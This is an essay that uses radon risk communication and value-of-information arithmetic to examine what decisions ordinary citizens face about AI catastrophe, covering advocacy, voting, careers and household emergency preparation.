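# What decisions ordinary citizens face about the risk of AI catastrophe

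## What does it mean to build a message about a risk around a decision?

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a hazard, usually between specialists and the public. Examples include flood maps, leaflets on contraception and health warnings on cigarettes. Many such messages start from what the specialists know. Some researchers instead use decision-focused design, which starts from what the reader could do about the hazard. They then choose the content from decision-relevant facts, those that could lead the reader to choose differently, given the reader's own values.

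AI catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of human control caused by advanced AI. It could result from misuse, such as a group using an AI system to design a pathogen, or from systems acting against the intentions of the people who build and run them. The term excludes everyday harms, such as a scammer cloning a relative's voice to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, or a hiring tool that marks down women. Those can be serious, but people can often do something about them on their own, such as hanging up and ringing the relative back. It is much less clear what a private person could do about a catastrophe. People also disagree about how likely one is, and some expect more harm from regulation than from the technology. They face the same decisions as people who are worried, so a message built around a decision has to be useful to them too.

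Risk communicators have long disagreed about how hard to push the reader. Ann Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, distinguishes advocacy, which tries to bring about a behaviour, from decision support, which gives people enough information to decide by their own values. Her example is *A Citizen's Guide to Radon*, a pamphlet from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wrote the 1986 edition to help readers understand radon and decide whether they needed to act, but in the 1992 edition it aimed to "encourage risk reduction" and told everyone to test. Decision support seems the better fit for a disputed hazard, since a reader can use the information and still decline to act.

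The mental-models method is a procedure for helping people make decisions, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed about thirty years ago. A mental model is a person's mix of facts, guesses and mistakes about how something works. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe the steps in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Researchers first ask members of the intended audience about their goals and options, gather the science that bears on those options, and draw it as a diagram of what influences what. They then interview people with open-ended questions and compare the answers with the diagram. Finally, they write a message that fills the gaps and test it on readers before release.

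### The radon example

Radon was one of the method's first subjects, and it is close to an ideal one. It is an invisible, odourless radioactive gas that rises from the ground and enters houses through cracks in the foundations. It is second only to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, according to *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (Timmons and Lunn, 2022). Nobody can detect it without a test, so a homeowner has a short series of choices, which Bostrom lists in order: whether to test, whether to test again, whether to repair, and whether to test once more to see if the repair worked. Repairing is a protective action, meaning one that lowers a person's own exposure to a hazard.

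Governments publish a radon level at which they advise people to act. Ireland's reference level is 200 becquerels per cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the EPA's action level is 4 picocuries per litre, or about 148 becquerels per cubic metre. A test kit costs $10 to $30 in the United States and about €40 in Ireland, according to Timmons and Lunn.

People need to know less than one might think to make a good decision about radon, but they often don't know it. In the open-ended interviews that Bostrom reports, 63% of interviewees said that radon causes cancer, only 21% named lung cancer, and 58% believed that radon affects plants. Half of them left out ways of reducing radon even when the interviewer prompted them directly. Morgan and Fischhoff describe a more harmful belief than the one about plants, which is that radon is a long-lasting contaminant,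 like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. Someone who believes this has little reason to test, because they would think the house is spoiled whatever the reading. But radon decays within days, so the air clears once the inflow stops.

The fact that radon decays is therefore relevant to this person's decision, but, as Bostrom points out, the fact that lead is one of the products is not, even though a physicist might find it more interesting. Much of what experts and the public argue about also does little to help with such a decision. In 1987 EPA experts ranked indoor radon at the top of 31 environmental problems, while polls of the public put it at or near the bottom of 25. That gap matters a lot to someone who sets an agency's budget. A homeowner can take it as a hint that radon is worth considering, but she learns nothing from it about her own basement.

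In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Bostrom warns that telling people how severe a risk is, without telling them how to control it, may only cause needless worry.

### What a radon test is worth

In decision theory, the value of information measures how much better a person can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. The calculation for radon takes a few lines.

Let p be the chance that a home is above the reference level, L the loss that a repair averts in such a home, and C the cost of the repair, with L greater than C. In a home below the level, assume that repair averts nothing. A householder who has not tested can leave the house alone, with an expected loss of pL, or repair it blind for C. She does best by taking whichever is smaller. With a perfect test she pays for a repair only if the home is high, so her expected cost is pC. The value of the test is the difference between the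 two situations, min(pL, C) − pC, which is the same as

V = p(L − C) − max(0, pL − C).

The term p(L − C) is what she gains over leaving the house alone if she tests and repairs only when the reading is high. The other term subtracts what she could have gained by repairing without testing. This term is zero unless a high reading is likely enough to make an untested repair worthwhile. If V exceeds the price of the kit, she should buy one, assuming she weighs losses simply by their probability.

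Timmons and Lunn give real values of p. They expect 5% of homes to be above the reference level in the areas of Ireland that the authorities class as lower risk, 10% in moderate-risk areas, and at least 20% in high-risk areas. The other two numbers in the table below, L = €6,000 and C = €1,500, are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. L in particular is a matter of judgement, since it puts a price on a smaller chance of lung cancer. It should be larger for a household of smokers, because radon is more dangerous to them.

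| Area | Chance that a home is high | Value of a perfect test | Value less a €40 kit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower risk | 5% | €225 | €185 |
| Moderate risk | 10% | €450 | €410 |
| High risk | 20% (the minimum) | €900 | €860 |

The EPA estimates the US figure at about one home in fifteen. If we assume the same amounts in dollars, a perfect test is worth $300, ten times the price of the most expensive kit.

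The case for buying the kit doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Even in a lower-risk area, with the repair still at €1,500, L could fall to €2,300 before a €40 kit stopped being worth its price. With L at €6,000, the kit is worth buying once the chance of a high reading passes about 0.9%. Real tests make errors and are worth somewhat less than perfect ones, but the margin is wide enough to allow for that.

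The value of the test rises with p until p equals C/L, here 25%, where it reaches €1,125, and then it falls. A householder who is 90% sure that her home is high would repair it anyway, so the test is worth only €150 to her, for the chance that it spares her an unnecessary bill. Information is worth most to people who are near the point where they would change their minds, so a more probable hazard does not always make it more valuable.

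### When does a person face a decision?

In several circumstances V drops to zero, and between them they give a workable account of what it takes to face a decision about a hazard. Four things have to hold:

1. At least two options are open. A tenant who can neither repair nor move gets nothing from a reading except worry.
2. The options lead to different outcomes. If repairs did not lower radon, L would be zero, and nobody would have a use for the test.
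3. The best option depends on what the person believes about the hazard. If the repair cost more than the loss it averts, she would leave the house alone however sure she was of a high reading. If it cost nothing, she would go ahead on the faintest suspicion. Only when C lies between zero and L is there a degree of belief, C/L, at which the answer changes.
4. The person can obtain some fact that could change the choice. Plenty of true facts could not. Suppose a leaflet moves a householder's estimate from 5% to 10%. At both figures she should buy the kit, and without a kit she should repair at neither, so the leaflet has made her better informed and changed nothing.

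A homeowner who is unsure about radon and can afford the repair meets all four conditions. The conditions do not include the size of the hazard or agreement with the experts. A homeowner who thinks radon is mostly hype still faces the decision if some test result would make her call a builder. Similarly, a person can have nothing to decide about a hazard far worse than radon.

That possibility matters for AI catastrophe, because ordinary citizens have no equivalent of ordering a radon test kit or sealing their foundations. Bostrom already allowed for hazards of this sort. She writes that people face two kinds of decision about most risks: decisions about their own family's exposure, over which they have considerable control, and decisions in democratic government, where they have limited control but can contribute to the debate. The radon calculation covers only the first kind. With a shared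 hazard such as climate change, one person's act hardly alters the outcome, so the condition that options lead to different outcomes is harder to meet.

### Does the approach work?

The theory is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the classic test, *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared three brochures about indoor radon, two developed with the mental-models method and one that already existed. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of the brochures or to an unrelated filler task.

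Students spoke their thoughts aloud as they read. They took a 58-item true/false test of expert concepts and common misconceptions, on which they could also answer "maybe true", "maybe false" or "don't know". They then answered seven multiple-choice questions on health effects, detection and repair, did some open-ended recall, and worked on problems. Readers of the mental-models brochures scored better on knowledge and made more favourable comments.

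This is decent evidence that the brochures taught people something, but weak evidence about decisions. Undergraduates seldom own their homes, and none of the measures recorded whether anyone tested a home. The problem-solving questions come closest to measuring decisions, but only hypothetical ones. The same team wrote both the brochures and the questions, so the test may have favoured what the brochures happened to cover.

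A larger study, done before the method was fully developed, used criteria closer to the householder's problem. *Communicating radon risk effectively*, an interim report on a panel of 2,300 homeowners, compared six ways of explaining the risk: four experimental booklets, the EPA's *Citizen's Guide* and a one-page fact sheet. The researchers asked how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched their home's measured radon level, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide about a repair. The fact sheet did poorly on all three. In later results, a qualitative booklet produced the largest gain on the quiz, but the booklets with numbers did more to bring people's sense of the risk into line with their readings. The second result matters more if the aim is a good decision, and a quiz alone would not have shown it.

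*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a scoping review (a first mapping of a literature, less thorough than a systematic review) in the journal *Risk Analysis*, is the fullest account of the method's record. A search in February 2014 found more than 100 papers with empirical findings from the method. In about 90 of them, the researchers only interviewed or surveyed people. Only 12 studies went on to produce a message and test it. Of these, eight used some kind of control, five reported random assignment, and one measured behaviour.

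All 12 studies reported some positive effect, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The reviewers acknowledge that journals are less likely to publish failures, and they could rarely tell how the rival brochures had been developed. A mental-models brochure might therefore have done better only because it was prepared more carefully. Each of the seven American studies had at least one of the method's originators as an author, although the reviewers saw no sign that these studies had more favourable results than the rest.

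Two of the 12 have much the strongest designs, since both assigned people at random and followed them for months, but their results differ. Downs and colleagues (2004) gave American adolescent girls either an interactive video about sexually transmitted disease, built with the mental-models method, or written material, including a book with the same content. The video group knew no more than the others afterwards, but they were more likely to report abstaining from sex during the first three months, though not during the next three. Condom use did not differ. Clinical tests found disease about twice as often in the control groups. In Germany, Vogt and Schaefer (2012) compared two brochures on contraception, and the mental-models one did no better than the other on knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

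The American trial is the method's best single result, but it is odd because participants' behaviour changed while their knowledge did not. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that supplying the missing facts caused the change. The cause may have been the video format, practice in thinking through one's options, or something else. Whatever the cause, the trial suggests that quiz scores, the main measure in 11 of the 12 studies, are a poor way to judge such messages.

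### Few people test, even when the kit is free

The most awkward finding for the formula is that people buy few cheap radon test kits and don't rush to take free ones. Timmons and Lunn report that Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, which funded their research, has run schemes with free kits and still saw very low testing rates.

When a test is free, V is positive for anyone who has some doubt about her home and would repair it after a high reading. Some people may still not test because their p is low: they know radon is dangerous but assume it is in other people's houses. The 1,700 Irish adults in Timmons and Lunn's experiment fit that description. Before they looked at any map, they rated the severity of radon's effects at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, but the likelihood that their own home had high levels at only 2.9. People may also lack the motivation to test, because they tend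 to play down information that would oblige them to make an effort, and a test result might do that.

A third possible explanation is that a free kit does not make the repair any cheaper. A household that cannot afford the repair, or that values the reduction in risk at less than the repair costs, gains little from testing and can reasonably ignore the offer. We cannot tell from low uptake alone which explanation is right, and people who do not test may still understand the risk.

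The experiment gives some support to the explanation in terms of p. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the correct answers to a set of general questions about radon. This strengthened their belief that radon would harm them if they had it (L), but didn't change their estimate of whether they had it (p). Participants then used either one of 16 versions of an interactive risk map or the agency's existing map. Maps that gave a frequency for the area, such as one home in five, made people more willing to test than maps that described the risk as high. With the best version, 72% more people were willing to test than with the existing map.

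The fact that moved people was the one about their own area, as a decision-focused designer would hope. But Timmons and Lunn measured what people said they would do and pay. Few households take up a free kit, so the 72% is better used to rank the maps than to forecast how many more homes would be tested.

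## What happens to the method when no individual can avert the hazard?

A homeowner who repairs her house against radon pays for the work and breathes the cleaner air. If she writes to her senator and her letter helps pass a law that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, everyone benefits, including neighbours who never wrote and those who wrote to oppose the law. Her own share of the benefit is tiny. Economists call this a public good, and people tend to supply too little of it because each person can enjoy it without contributing.

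*Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon* (1989) separates hazards that government manages directly, such as toxic waste, from hazards that call for individual citizens to act. Communication about the second kind aims to help people respond well. When government is responsible, according to the article, the communicator more often "seeks nothing from citizens but acquiescence". This scheme would group AI catastrophe with toxic waste, but the public seems to have something to decide, because governments are still arguing about what to do and citizens have some say in who governs.

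We can distinguish three kinds of decision. A protective action, such as the radon repair, lowers the actor's own exposure. A contributory action can change a risk that everyone shares, but usually only if many other people act too. A planning decision is a choice about one's own life that depends on the likelihood of a catastrophe but does not change it.

| Candidate | Kind | A fact that could change the choice |
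| --- | --- | --- |
| Household preparation, such as storing food | Protective | Whether supplies would help in the catastrophes that some people survive |
| Saving more or less for old age | Planning | How likely a catastrophe is, and how soon |
| Voting | Contributory | Which candidate's policies would lower the risk |
| Contacting officials | Contributory | Whether the official is undecided, and what the bill would do |
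| Purchases, such as an AI subscription | Contributory | Whether lost sales change what a developer builds |
| Careers | Contributory and planning | Whether the work lowers the risk, and whether the occupation will last |
| Donations | Contributory | What the organisation would do with more money |

Careers appear under two kinds because a student can ask both whether a job will still exist in ten years and whether doing it would make AI safer, and the answers may differ.

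The facts in the last column have little in common, so it would be hard to write one leaflet for everybody. An estimate of how likely a catastrophe is could change how much someone saves, but it is of little use to a voter until she knows which policies would lower the risk.

### What is one contribution worth?

For a contributory act,

expected effect = pivotal chance × change in risk if pivotal × what is at stake.

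The pivotal chance is the probability that one person's act decides the collective outcome, such as whether a bill passes. The middle term is how much that outcome changes the chance of a catastrophe. The last term is what a catastrophe would destroy, which depends greatly on whose losses we count.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the letter to the senator has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the bill passes, that the bill would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that the catastrophe would kill everybody. The letter then lowers the writer's own chance of dying by one in a billion, which is the product of the first two numbers. If she values her safety at $10 million per life, that reduction is worth one cent to her. But it lowers the risk by the same amount for each of about eight billion people, so in expectation it saves about eight lives.

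Someone who cares only about herself therefore has no reason to write. But if the letter takes an hour, someone who values that hour at $30 should write it as long as she gives a stranger's life more than about one 2.7-millionth of the weight she gives her own. When everyone has the same amount to lose, the effect on everyone equals the effect on the actor multiplied by the number of people at risk, whatever the first two terms are.

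We have reason to be wary of this sort of arithmetic. If the bill lowered the risk by only a ten-thousandth as much as we assumed, we would still calculate that the letter brings the world $8,000 worth of benefit for $30 of effort. A conclusion that holds despite an error that large depends almost entirely on the last term, and anyone can use the same term to argue for a letter on the other side.

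The pivotal chance is the hardest term to picture, since a single letter rarely seems to decide anything, but a threshold makes it easier. Suppose a senator would change her vote after some unknown number of letters, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5,000. Each letter within that range then has a one-in-5,000 chance of being the one that changes her vote. Nearly all the letters achieve nothing, and no writer can tell in advance whether hers will make the difference. The pivotal chance for the bill is this chance multiplied by the chance that the senator's vote decides whether the bill passes.

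The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international pause on frontier AI development, is asking people to pledge to march in Washington. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge. *March to Stop Superintelligence* explains that large marches can be powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. An undated counter there showed 1,056 pledges. At that number, one more pledge is very unlikely to be decisive, but it requires almost nothing of the person making it, who has to travel only if the pledges reach the target. The threshold also keeps a pledge from contributing to a small march that could backfire.

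People often give a different argument for joining in. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if everyone stays home to protect their standing, no one will say in public what they believe in private. That is true of the group, but each reader controls only her own attendance, and the argument doesn't show how much that changes. She might still go because she wants to stand up for what she believes. The formula omits this motive, which may well explain more marches than the expected effect does.

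### Would the policy lower the risk or raise it?

So far we have assumed that the bill helps, but even people who agree that the danger is serious disagree about this. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, regards AI as a leading danger. In *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream* (2023), it tentatively favoured some government action but warned that governments might act in ways that increase the overall risk. In November 2026 it called an AI bill that it attributed to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "counterproductive". A citizen who simply asks her representative to "support AI regulation" could end up supporting a bill like that one.

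Similar doubts apply to technical work. MIRI's *Take Action* lists alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as a promising career. But it warns that such research often overlaps with work that makes AI more capable, so it can easily do more harm than good.

Others think that slowing down is the dangerous policy. PolitiBrawl's *Top conservative podcasters spar over the coming AI future* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, argued that the United States cannot slow down because China won't wait. He also wants to advance open-source AI so that a later government cannot confine everyone to models it has approved. MIRI's organisers accept part of his premise. They say that a ban in one country alone would be useless because development would continue elsewhere, so they conclude that the world needs a treaty.

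We can put the disagreement into the formula. Let r be the reader's probability that a policy lowers the risk, by an amount a, and suppose that otherwise it raises the risk by b. The expected change is a reduction of

ra − (1 − r)b,

which is positive only when r is greater than b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, she should support the policy only if she thinks it more likely than not to help. In the letter example, a reader who is 60% confident expects to save 1.6 lives instead of eight. At 50% the letter is worth nothing, and at 40% it costs 1.6 lives, so she should write to oppose the bill.

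Making the hazard sound worse does not help the reader at 50% decide, because the total is zero however much is at stake. For a reader who thinks the policy would backfire, higher stakes are a reason to oppose it more strongly. Much of what campaigners say about AI catastrophe concerns how bad it would be, which is the one term that does not affect which side to take.

The probability of a catastrophe does matter once we count the law's other effects, such as delaying a medicine or slowing economic growth. Let K be the total harm from these effects to everyone. The law is worth having if the reduction in risk multiplied by the stakes exceeds K. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will think that no law can reduce the risk by much, so even a modest K is enough for her to oppose it. The chance that her letter decides the outcome multiplies both the benefit and K, so it doesn't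 affect which side she should take, though it does affect whether the letter is worth an hour.

The reader who is 60% confident that the bill helps would make a better choice if she knew whether it does. Assuming that a letter against the bill is as likely to decide the matter as a letter for it, she would write on the right side and save eight lives in expectation either way, compared with 1.6 if she acted on her current belief. The information is therefore worth 6.4 lives to the world and about 0.8 cents to her. For radon, the information was worth hundreds of euros, all of it to the person who bought the kit.

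The mental-models method has usually given readers facts that benefit them personally. For a contributory decision, it has to rely on readers who want to get the answer right for others' sake or who find the question interesting. The small personal benefit of learning about such hazards can't fully explain public ignorance, though, because people were also badly informed about radon, which they could reduce in their own homes.

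### How did researchers handle earlier hazards that people share?

Some spacecraft get their electricity from the heat of plutonium, which an accident could scatter over people who have almost no practical way to protect themselves. Citizens can, however, decide whether to support such missions. Michael Maharik and Baruch Fischhoff applied the mental-models approach to this hazard in the early 1990s. For *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (1992), they studied lay activists, who were a sensible audience because the only decisions were political and activists had already chosen to take part in politics. In *Risk Knowledge and Risk Attitudes Regarding Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (1993), they examined how knowledge of the technology relates to attitudes towards it. That relation matters to anyone designing communication around citizens' decisions, because explaining how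 plutonium disperses is useful to citizens only if it could change what some of them support.

Climate change offers far more evidence on that relation. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues interviewed members of the public for *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994). Most thought global warming was bad and highly likely, and many believed it had already started. But they confused it with the loss of the ozone layer, and they listed aerosol sprays and pollution in general with cars and industry as main causes. Some took the phrase "greenhouse effect" literally and expected a steamy climate.

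These mistakes affected the remedies interviewees proposed, which were mostly general pollution controls with few specific links to carbon dioxide or energy use. Many also seemed unfamiliar with the ban on non-essential uses of CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases once common in spray cans. A worried shopper who gave up spray cans would have achieved roughly nothing while believing she was helping.

In a companion survey, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) found that two groups of well-educated laypeople had a poor grasp of two facts: any significant warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide, and most of the extra carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels. Those are the main facts someone needs to choose between an energy tax and a recycling scheme. The respondents also had trouble telling actions that address climate change from good environmental practice in general.

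In 2009, after climate change had become a big political issue, Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to a similar group (*Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, 2010). They found that people had begun to distinguish the problem from ozone depletion. Seventeen years of publicity had taught people a lot about the topic, but many still did not fully appreciate the two central facts, which they needed in order to choose a policy.

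In a conference abstract for a later study, Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson (2011) name two decisions they had in mind: which public policies to support, and whether to consider the environment when buying things. They assume that how effectively a democracy responds to climate change depends on how well the public understands it. This is plausible, but it concerns the public as a whole and leaves out the chance that any one reader's decision changes the outcome.

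The interviews also don't show that correcting a belief changes anyone's politics. A person may agree that sprays cause warming only because she is worried about the environment and agrees with anything that sounds green. If so, her answer expresses that worry, and correcting it might not change her support for policies.

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues ran a better test in *Fighting Climate Change* (2022). They surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed a random subset short educational videos. One video covered the effects of climate change in the viewer's own country. Others explained how three policies work: a ban on combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax with cash payments to households, and a green infrastructure programme. Explaining the policies raised support for them, while describing only the effects of climate change did not.

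This is about as close as the evidence comes to the decision-focused prediction. Support was associated with beliefs about three things: whether the policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect poor households, and how it would affect the respondent's own household. Only the first concerns the hazard, while the other two concern K in the formula, which a climate scientist drawing an expert diagram could easily leave out.

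I would not assume the result applies to AI. The respondents had heard about the effects of climate change for decades, so they may have learned nothing new from one more video, whereas many people have never heard an argument for why AI could cause a catastrophe. The outcome was also stated support in a survey, which respondents could give without committing to anything.

### Does a focus on individuals get in the way of policy?

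In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that research on individual behaviour can do damage. They contrast two ways of seeing a social problem. In the i-frame, individuals cause the problem by choosing badly, and the remedy is to help them choose better within the existing rules. In the s-frame, the rules and institutions cause the problem, and the remedy is to change them, for instance with a tax or a regulation.

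They argue that measures aimed at individuals, such as reminders and better default options, tend to have small effects, and that researchers' and officials' work on these measures draws attention and support away from systemic change. Companies that would lose from regulation have noticed this, and some promote the i-frame themselves. The standard example is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea that each of us should calculate a personal carbon footprint.

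The second part has experimental support. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), ran six experiments in which people could support a carbon tax. Support fell when the researchers introduced an alternative scheme that would enrol households in green energy by default. They think the easy measure gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the default would achieve, introducing it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still supported the default.

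Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber, however, found in a 2021 paper that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour rarely hinders support for climate policy and can boost it. Defenders of behavioural policy, including Cass Sunstein, also reply that a government can use both kinds of measure, and that a cheap one can be worth having even if it solves only a small part of the problem. I think crowding out is real but avoidable. It seems most likely when people overestimate how much the small measure achieves, and a sentence stating its true effect can correct that.

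The critique applies to a leaflet that tells people to store food or use chatbots responsibly and implies that this deals with AI catastrophe, but not to voting or writing to an official, which are individual acts meant to influence the rules. A designer who starts from decisions could address the critique by including these political choices and saying plainly how little the private ones reduce the risk.

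Climate campaigners can measure the effect of small acts. In *How to choose a career in tech that benefits humanity*, an article for Fast Company, the founders of 80,000 Hours estimate that recycling avoids about 0.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide per year and giving up driving avoids just over 2 tonnes. They estimate that a $1,000 donation to the best climate charities averts about 100 tonnes. The last figure is debatable, but all three are in the same unit, and each tonne avoided makes some difference, with no threshold to reach first. Nobody has a comparable unit for cancelling an AI subscription or giving to an AI charity.

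### What do campaigners ask people to do?

Groups that want the public to act on AI catastrophe have had to decide what to ask for. MIRI currently asks people to do two things: contact their representatives to request an international pause, and pledge to march. Its older *Take Action* page put conversations first, and also covered careers and listed organisations to fund. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* and ControlAI's *How You Can Help* both offer online tools for contacting lawmakers. ControlAI says its tools take one to three minutes.

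PauseAI's *Take action* lists more options, including emails to politicians, protests, petitions, donations, flyers, social media and conversations with people one knows. PauseAI asks people who work in AI not to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It also advises people starting out in alignment research to consider campaigning for a pause instead, unless they are exceptionally talented.

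*Feel powerless about AI risk? Here are 7 concrete projects millions can help with*, by Rob Wiblin (80,000 Hours, November 2026), is for people who cannot change jobs. Wiblin first suggests telling friends, family and colleagues about one's concerns, speaking up on social media, contacting elected representatives, and arguing against false ideas in viral posts. He concedes that each person's effect is modest but thinks the public's combined effect could be enormous, probably larger than that of the AI companies. This matches the formula's pattern of small chances and large stakes, but he gives no number for the chance that one person's action is pivotal.

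Other writers on the same side are less sure that ordinary people can do much. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that most of us cannot meaningfully change the course of AI development, and calls for a broader movement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the blogger says he is still working out a good answer for readers who are not founders, mathematicians or AI company staff. In the meantime, he offers what he calls a boring boilerplate list, which includes voting guides, and small donations to candidates and partisan groups that cannot accept some kinds of institutional money.

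Those two items point to a kind of action that ordinary citizens can take and large funders cannot take for them. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, calls such acts "non-delegatable". Each person has one vote, one place in a march, and a limit on campaign donations, even a billionaire who can hire a hundred researchers. Yet neither MIRI nor PauseAI lists voting or asks people to change which AI products they buy.

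Those lists include no protective or planning decisions. That is understandable, since campaigners want to change the risk, but someone they have just convinced may first want to know what to do about her pension or her children. *It's still up to us in 2027*, another 80,000 Hours piece from November 2026, does mention planning, but as something to give up. Rodriguez, its author, writes that she would like to spend the next year in a normal job, thinking about a second child, but will work on AI safety instead.

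The lists are also written for readers who have already decided whether a pause would help. PauseAI advises supporters to leave out caveats by default and bring them up when someone asks. In Bostrom's terms that is advocacy rather than decision support, and it doesn't help a reader who sees a 50% chance that a pause would help. MIRI's older advice is more careful. It tells supporters to be candid, to ask what others believe, and to beware of backing an action just because something must be done.

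Some campaign messages leave out the link between the hazard and the remedy, which the climate interviewees also lacked. MIRI launched a public campaign in late 2026 with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objects that the video conveys that extinction would be bad, which everyone accepts, and then calls for stopping superintelligence without defining it or explaining how it could cause extinction. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have encountered the idea before. Both may be right about different viewers, but the climate experiment gives some reason to side with rcc.

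Wiblin argues that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence at home if it made this a top priority. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and the computers they need cost tens of billions of dollars, come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known sites. Lonsdale's objection about China would still apply. Wiblin's answer is a treaty, or failing that, persuasion, concessions and threats, with sabotage of Chinese projects as a last resort. Even if he is right about the factories, sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival might not make the world safer.

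## Can people protect themselves or plan their lives around the risk?

Campaigners leave protective and planning decisions off their lists, but of all the candidates these are the most like testing a home for radon, because the person who acts gets most of the benefit. The size of that benefit depends on the form a catastrophe takes. Stored water would get a family through three days without a mains supply but would not protect them from a virus.

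*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preparation can help only in disasters that are severe but survivable. Even the best bunker would be useless if AI killed everyone, and unnecessary if life went on much as before. The post identifies AI-aided pandemics and cyberattacks as the main candidates for disasters where preparation could help.

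| Scenario | What a household can do | How much it helps | Where protection ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-aided cyberattack or long power cut | Keep copies of important files offline, add a second login step to bank and email accounts, store water, food and some cash | Three days of supplies cover three days of basic needs, and an offline copy saves whatever it holds | When water, payments or deliveries stay down for weeks |
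| AI-aided pandemic | Wear well-fitting masks, store enough food and medicine to stay at home, move somewhere remote | An FFP2 mask must filter at least 94% of test particles, but a loose one leaks. The effect over a whole pandemic is unknown | When someone has to go out for work, care or supplies |
| Loss of control short of extinction | Use the same supplies during any early disruption | Unknown | No household measure gives people back control |
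| Extinction | Nothing | Not at all | At the outset |

These measures work best against the mildest events, such as a three-day power cut that kills few people, which would not count as an AI catastrophe. In a far more severe case, where AI systems ran the economy and nobody could switch them off, it is hard to guess what a household would need, and food might still be plentiful.

Moving to a remote area is the most expensive item in the table and the hardest to judge. It would reduce contact with infected people, but every year the family would lose work and live far from a hospital, whether or not a pandemic came. The post suggests a much lower limit of perhaps a week of effort and a few hundred pounds. The money should go on cheap things that are useful in many emergencies.

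Preparing for a pandemic with 40 hours of work and £300 of supplies costs £1,500 if time is valued at £30 an hour. For someone who values her safety at £10 million per life, that is worth spending if it lowers her chance of dying by at least 0.015 percentage points. If she thinks she has a 1% chance of dying in an AI-aided pandemic, her preparations need only cut that to 0.985%. If she puts the chance at 0.01%, they are not worth £1,500 on those grounds even if they eliminate the risk.

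Stored water is as useful after a flood as after an AI catastrophe, so someone deciding whether to keep some should add up the chances of every emergency in which she would need it. For many households the total will justify a modest emergency kit even without counting the risk from AI, so their opinion of AI won't affect the decision.

### What governments advise, and how many people follow it

In March 2025 the European Commission recommended that people be able to manage on their own for 72 hours. Its strategy covered floods, fires, pandemics and military attacks, and drew partly on pamphlets from Germany and the Nordic countries (The Irish Times, *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack*, 2025). More detailed guidelines followed on 3 November 2026. They are not binding, and each country can adapt the list of supplies to its own risks (Fakti.bg, *Citizens Should Be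 Prepared to Cope for 72 Hours in a Crisis*).

*Europska unija upozorava građane* ("The European Union warns citizens"), on the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas, lists supplies the Commission suggests keeping at home, including drinking water, food that needs no cooking, medicines, a battery radio, charged power banks, and cash in small notes and coins. *Κιτ Επιβίωσης 72 Ωρών* ("72-hour survival kit"), from the Greek channel Star.gr, also lists high-protection masks and puts the water needed at about two litres per person per day, or 24 litres for a family of four over three days.

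AI does not appear among the hazards in these accounts. Star.gr mentions cyberattacks, power cuts, extreme weather and industrial accidents. In *EU encourages stockpiling of 72 hours of food for emergencies* (2025), Dutch News quotes threats from the 2025 strategy, including armed conflict and foreign manipulation of information. The omission hardly matters for a household, since people need the same water whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system has stopped the pumps. The length of the disruption matters more. Three days of supplies is enough only if help arrives by then, and an attack that hit many countries at once could delay it for much longer.

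Many people are unprepared for even a three-day emergency. *Έκτακτες κρίσεις* ("Emergencies"), on the Greek site Flash.gr, reports a 2026 University of Latvia survey of ten cities, mostly in northern and eastern Europe. Only 8% of residents felt fairly or fully prepared, and 31% had enough drinking water for 72 hours. About 30% needed financial help to prepare. Among people with disabilities, 91% had no personal plan and 43% could not leave a dangerous place without assistance. Advice to prepare gives people in that position little to decide.

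A panel of 150 randomly selected EU citizens has asked for door-to-door visits and brochures on the 72-hour guidelines, according to the European Commission's *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026). Experience with free radon kits suggests that delivery alone may not achieve much.

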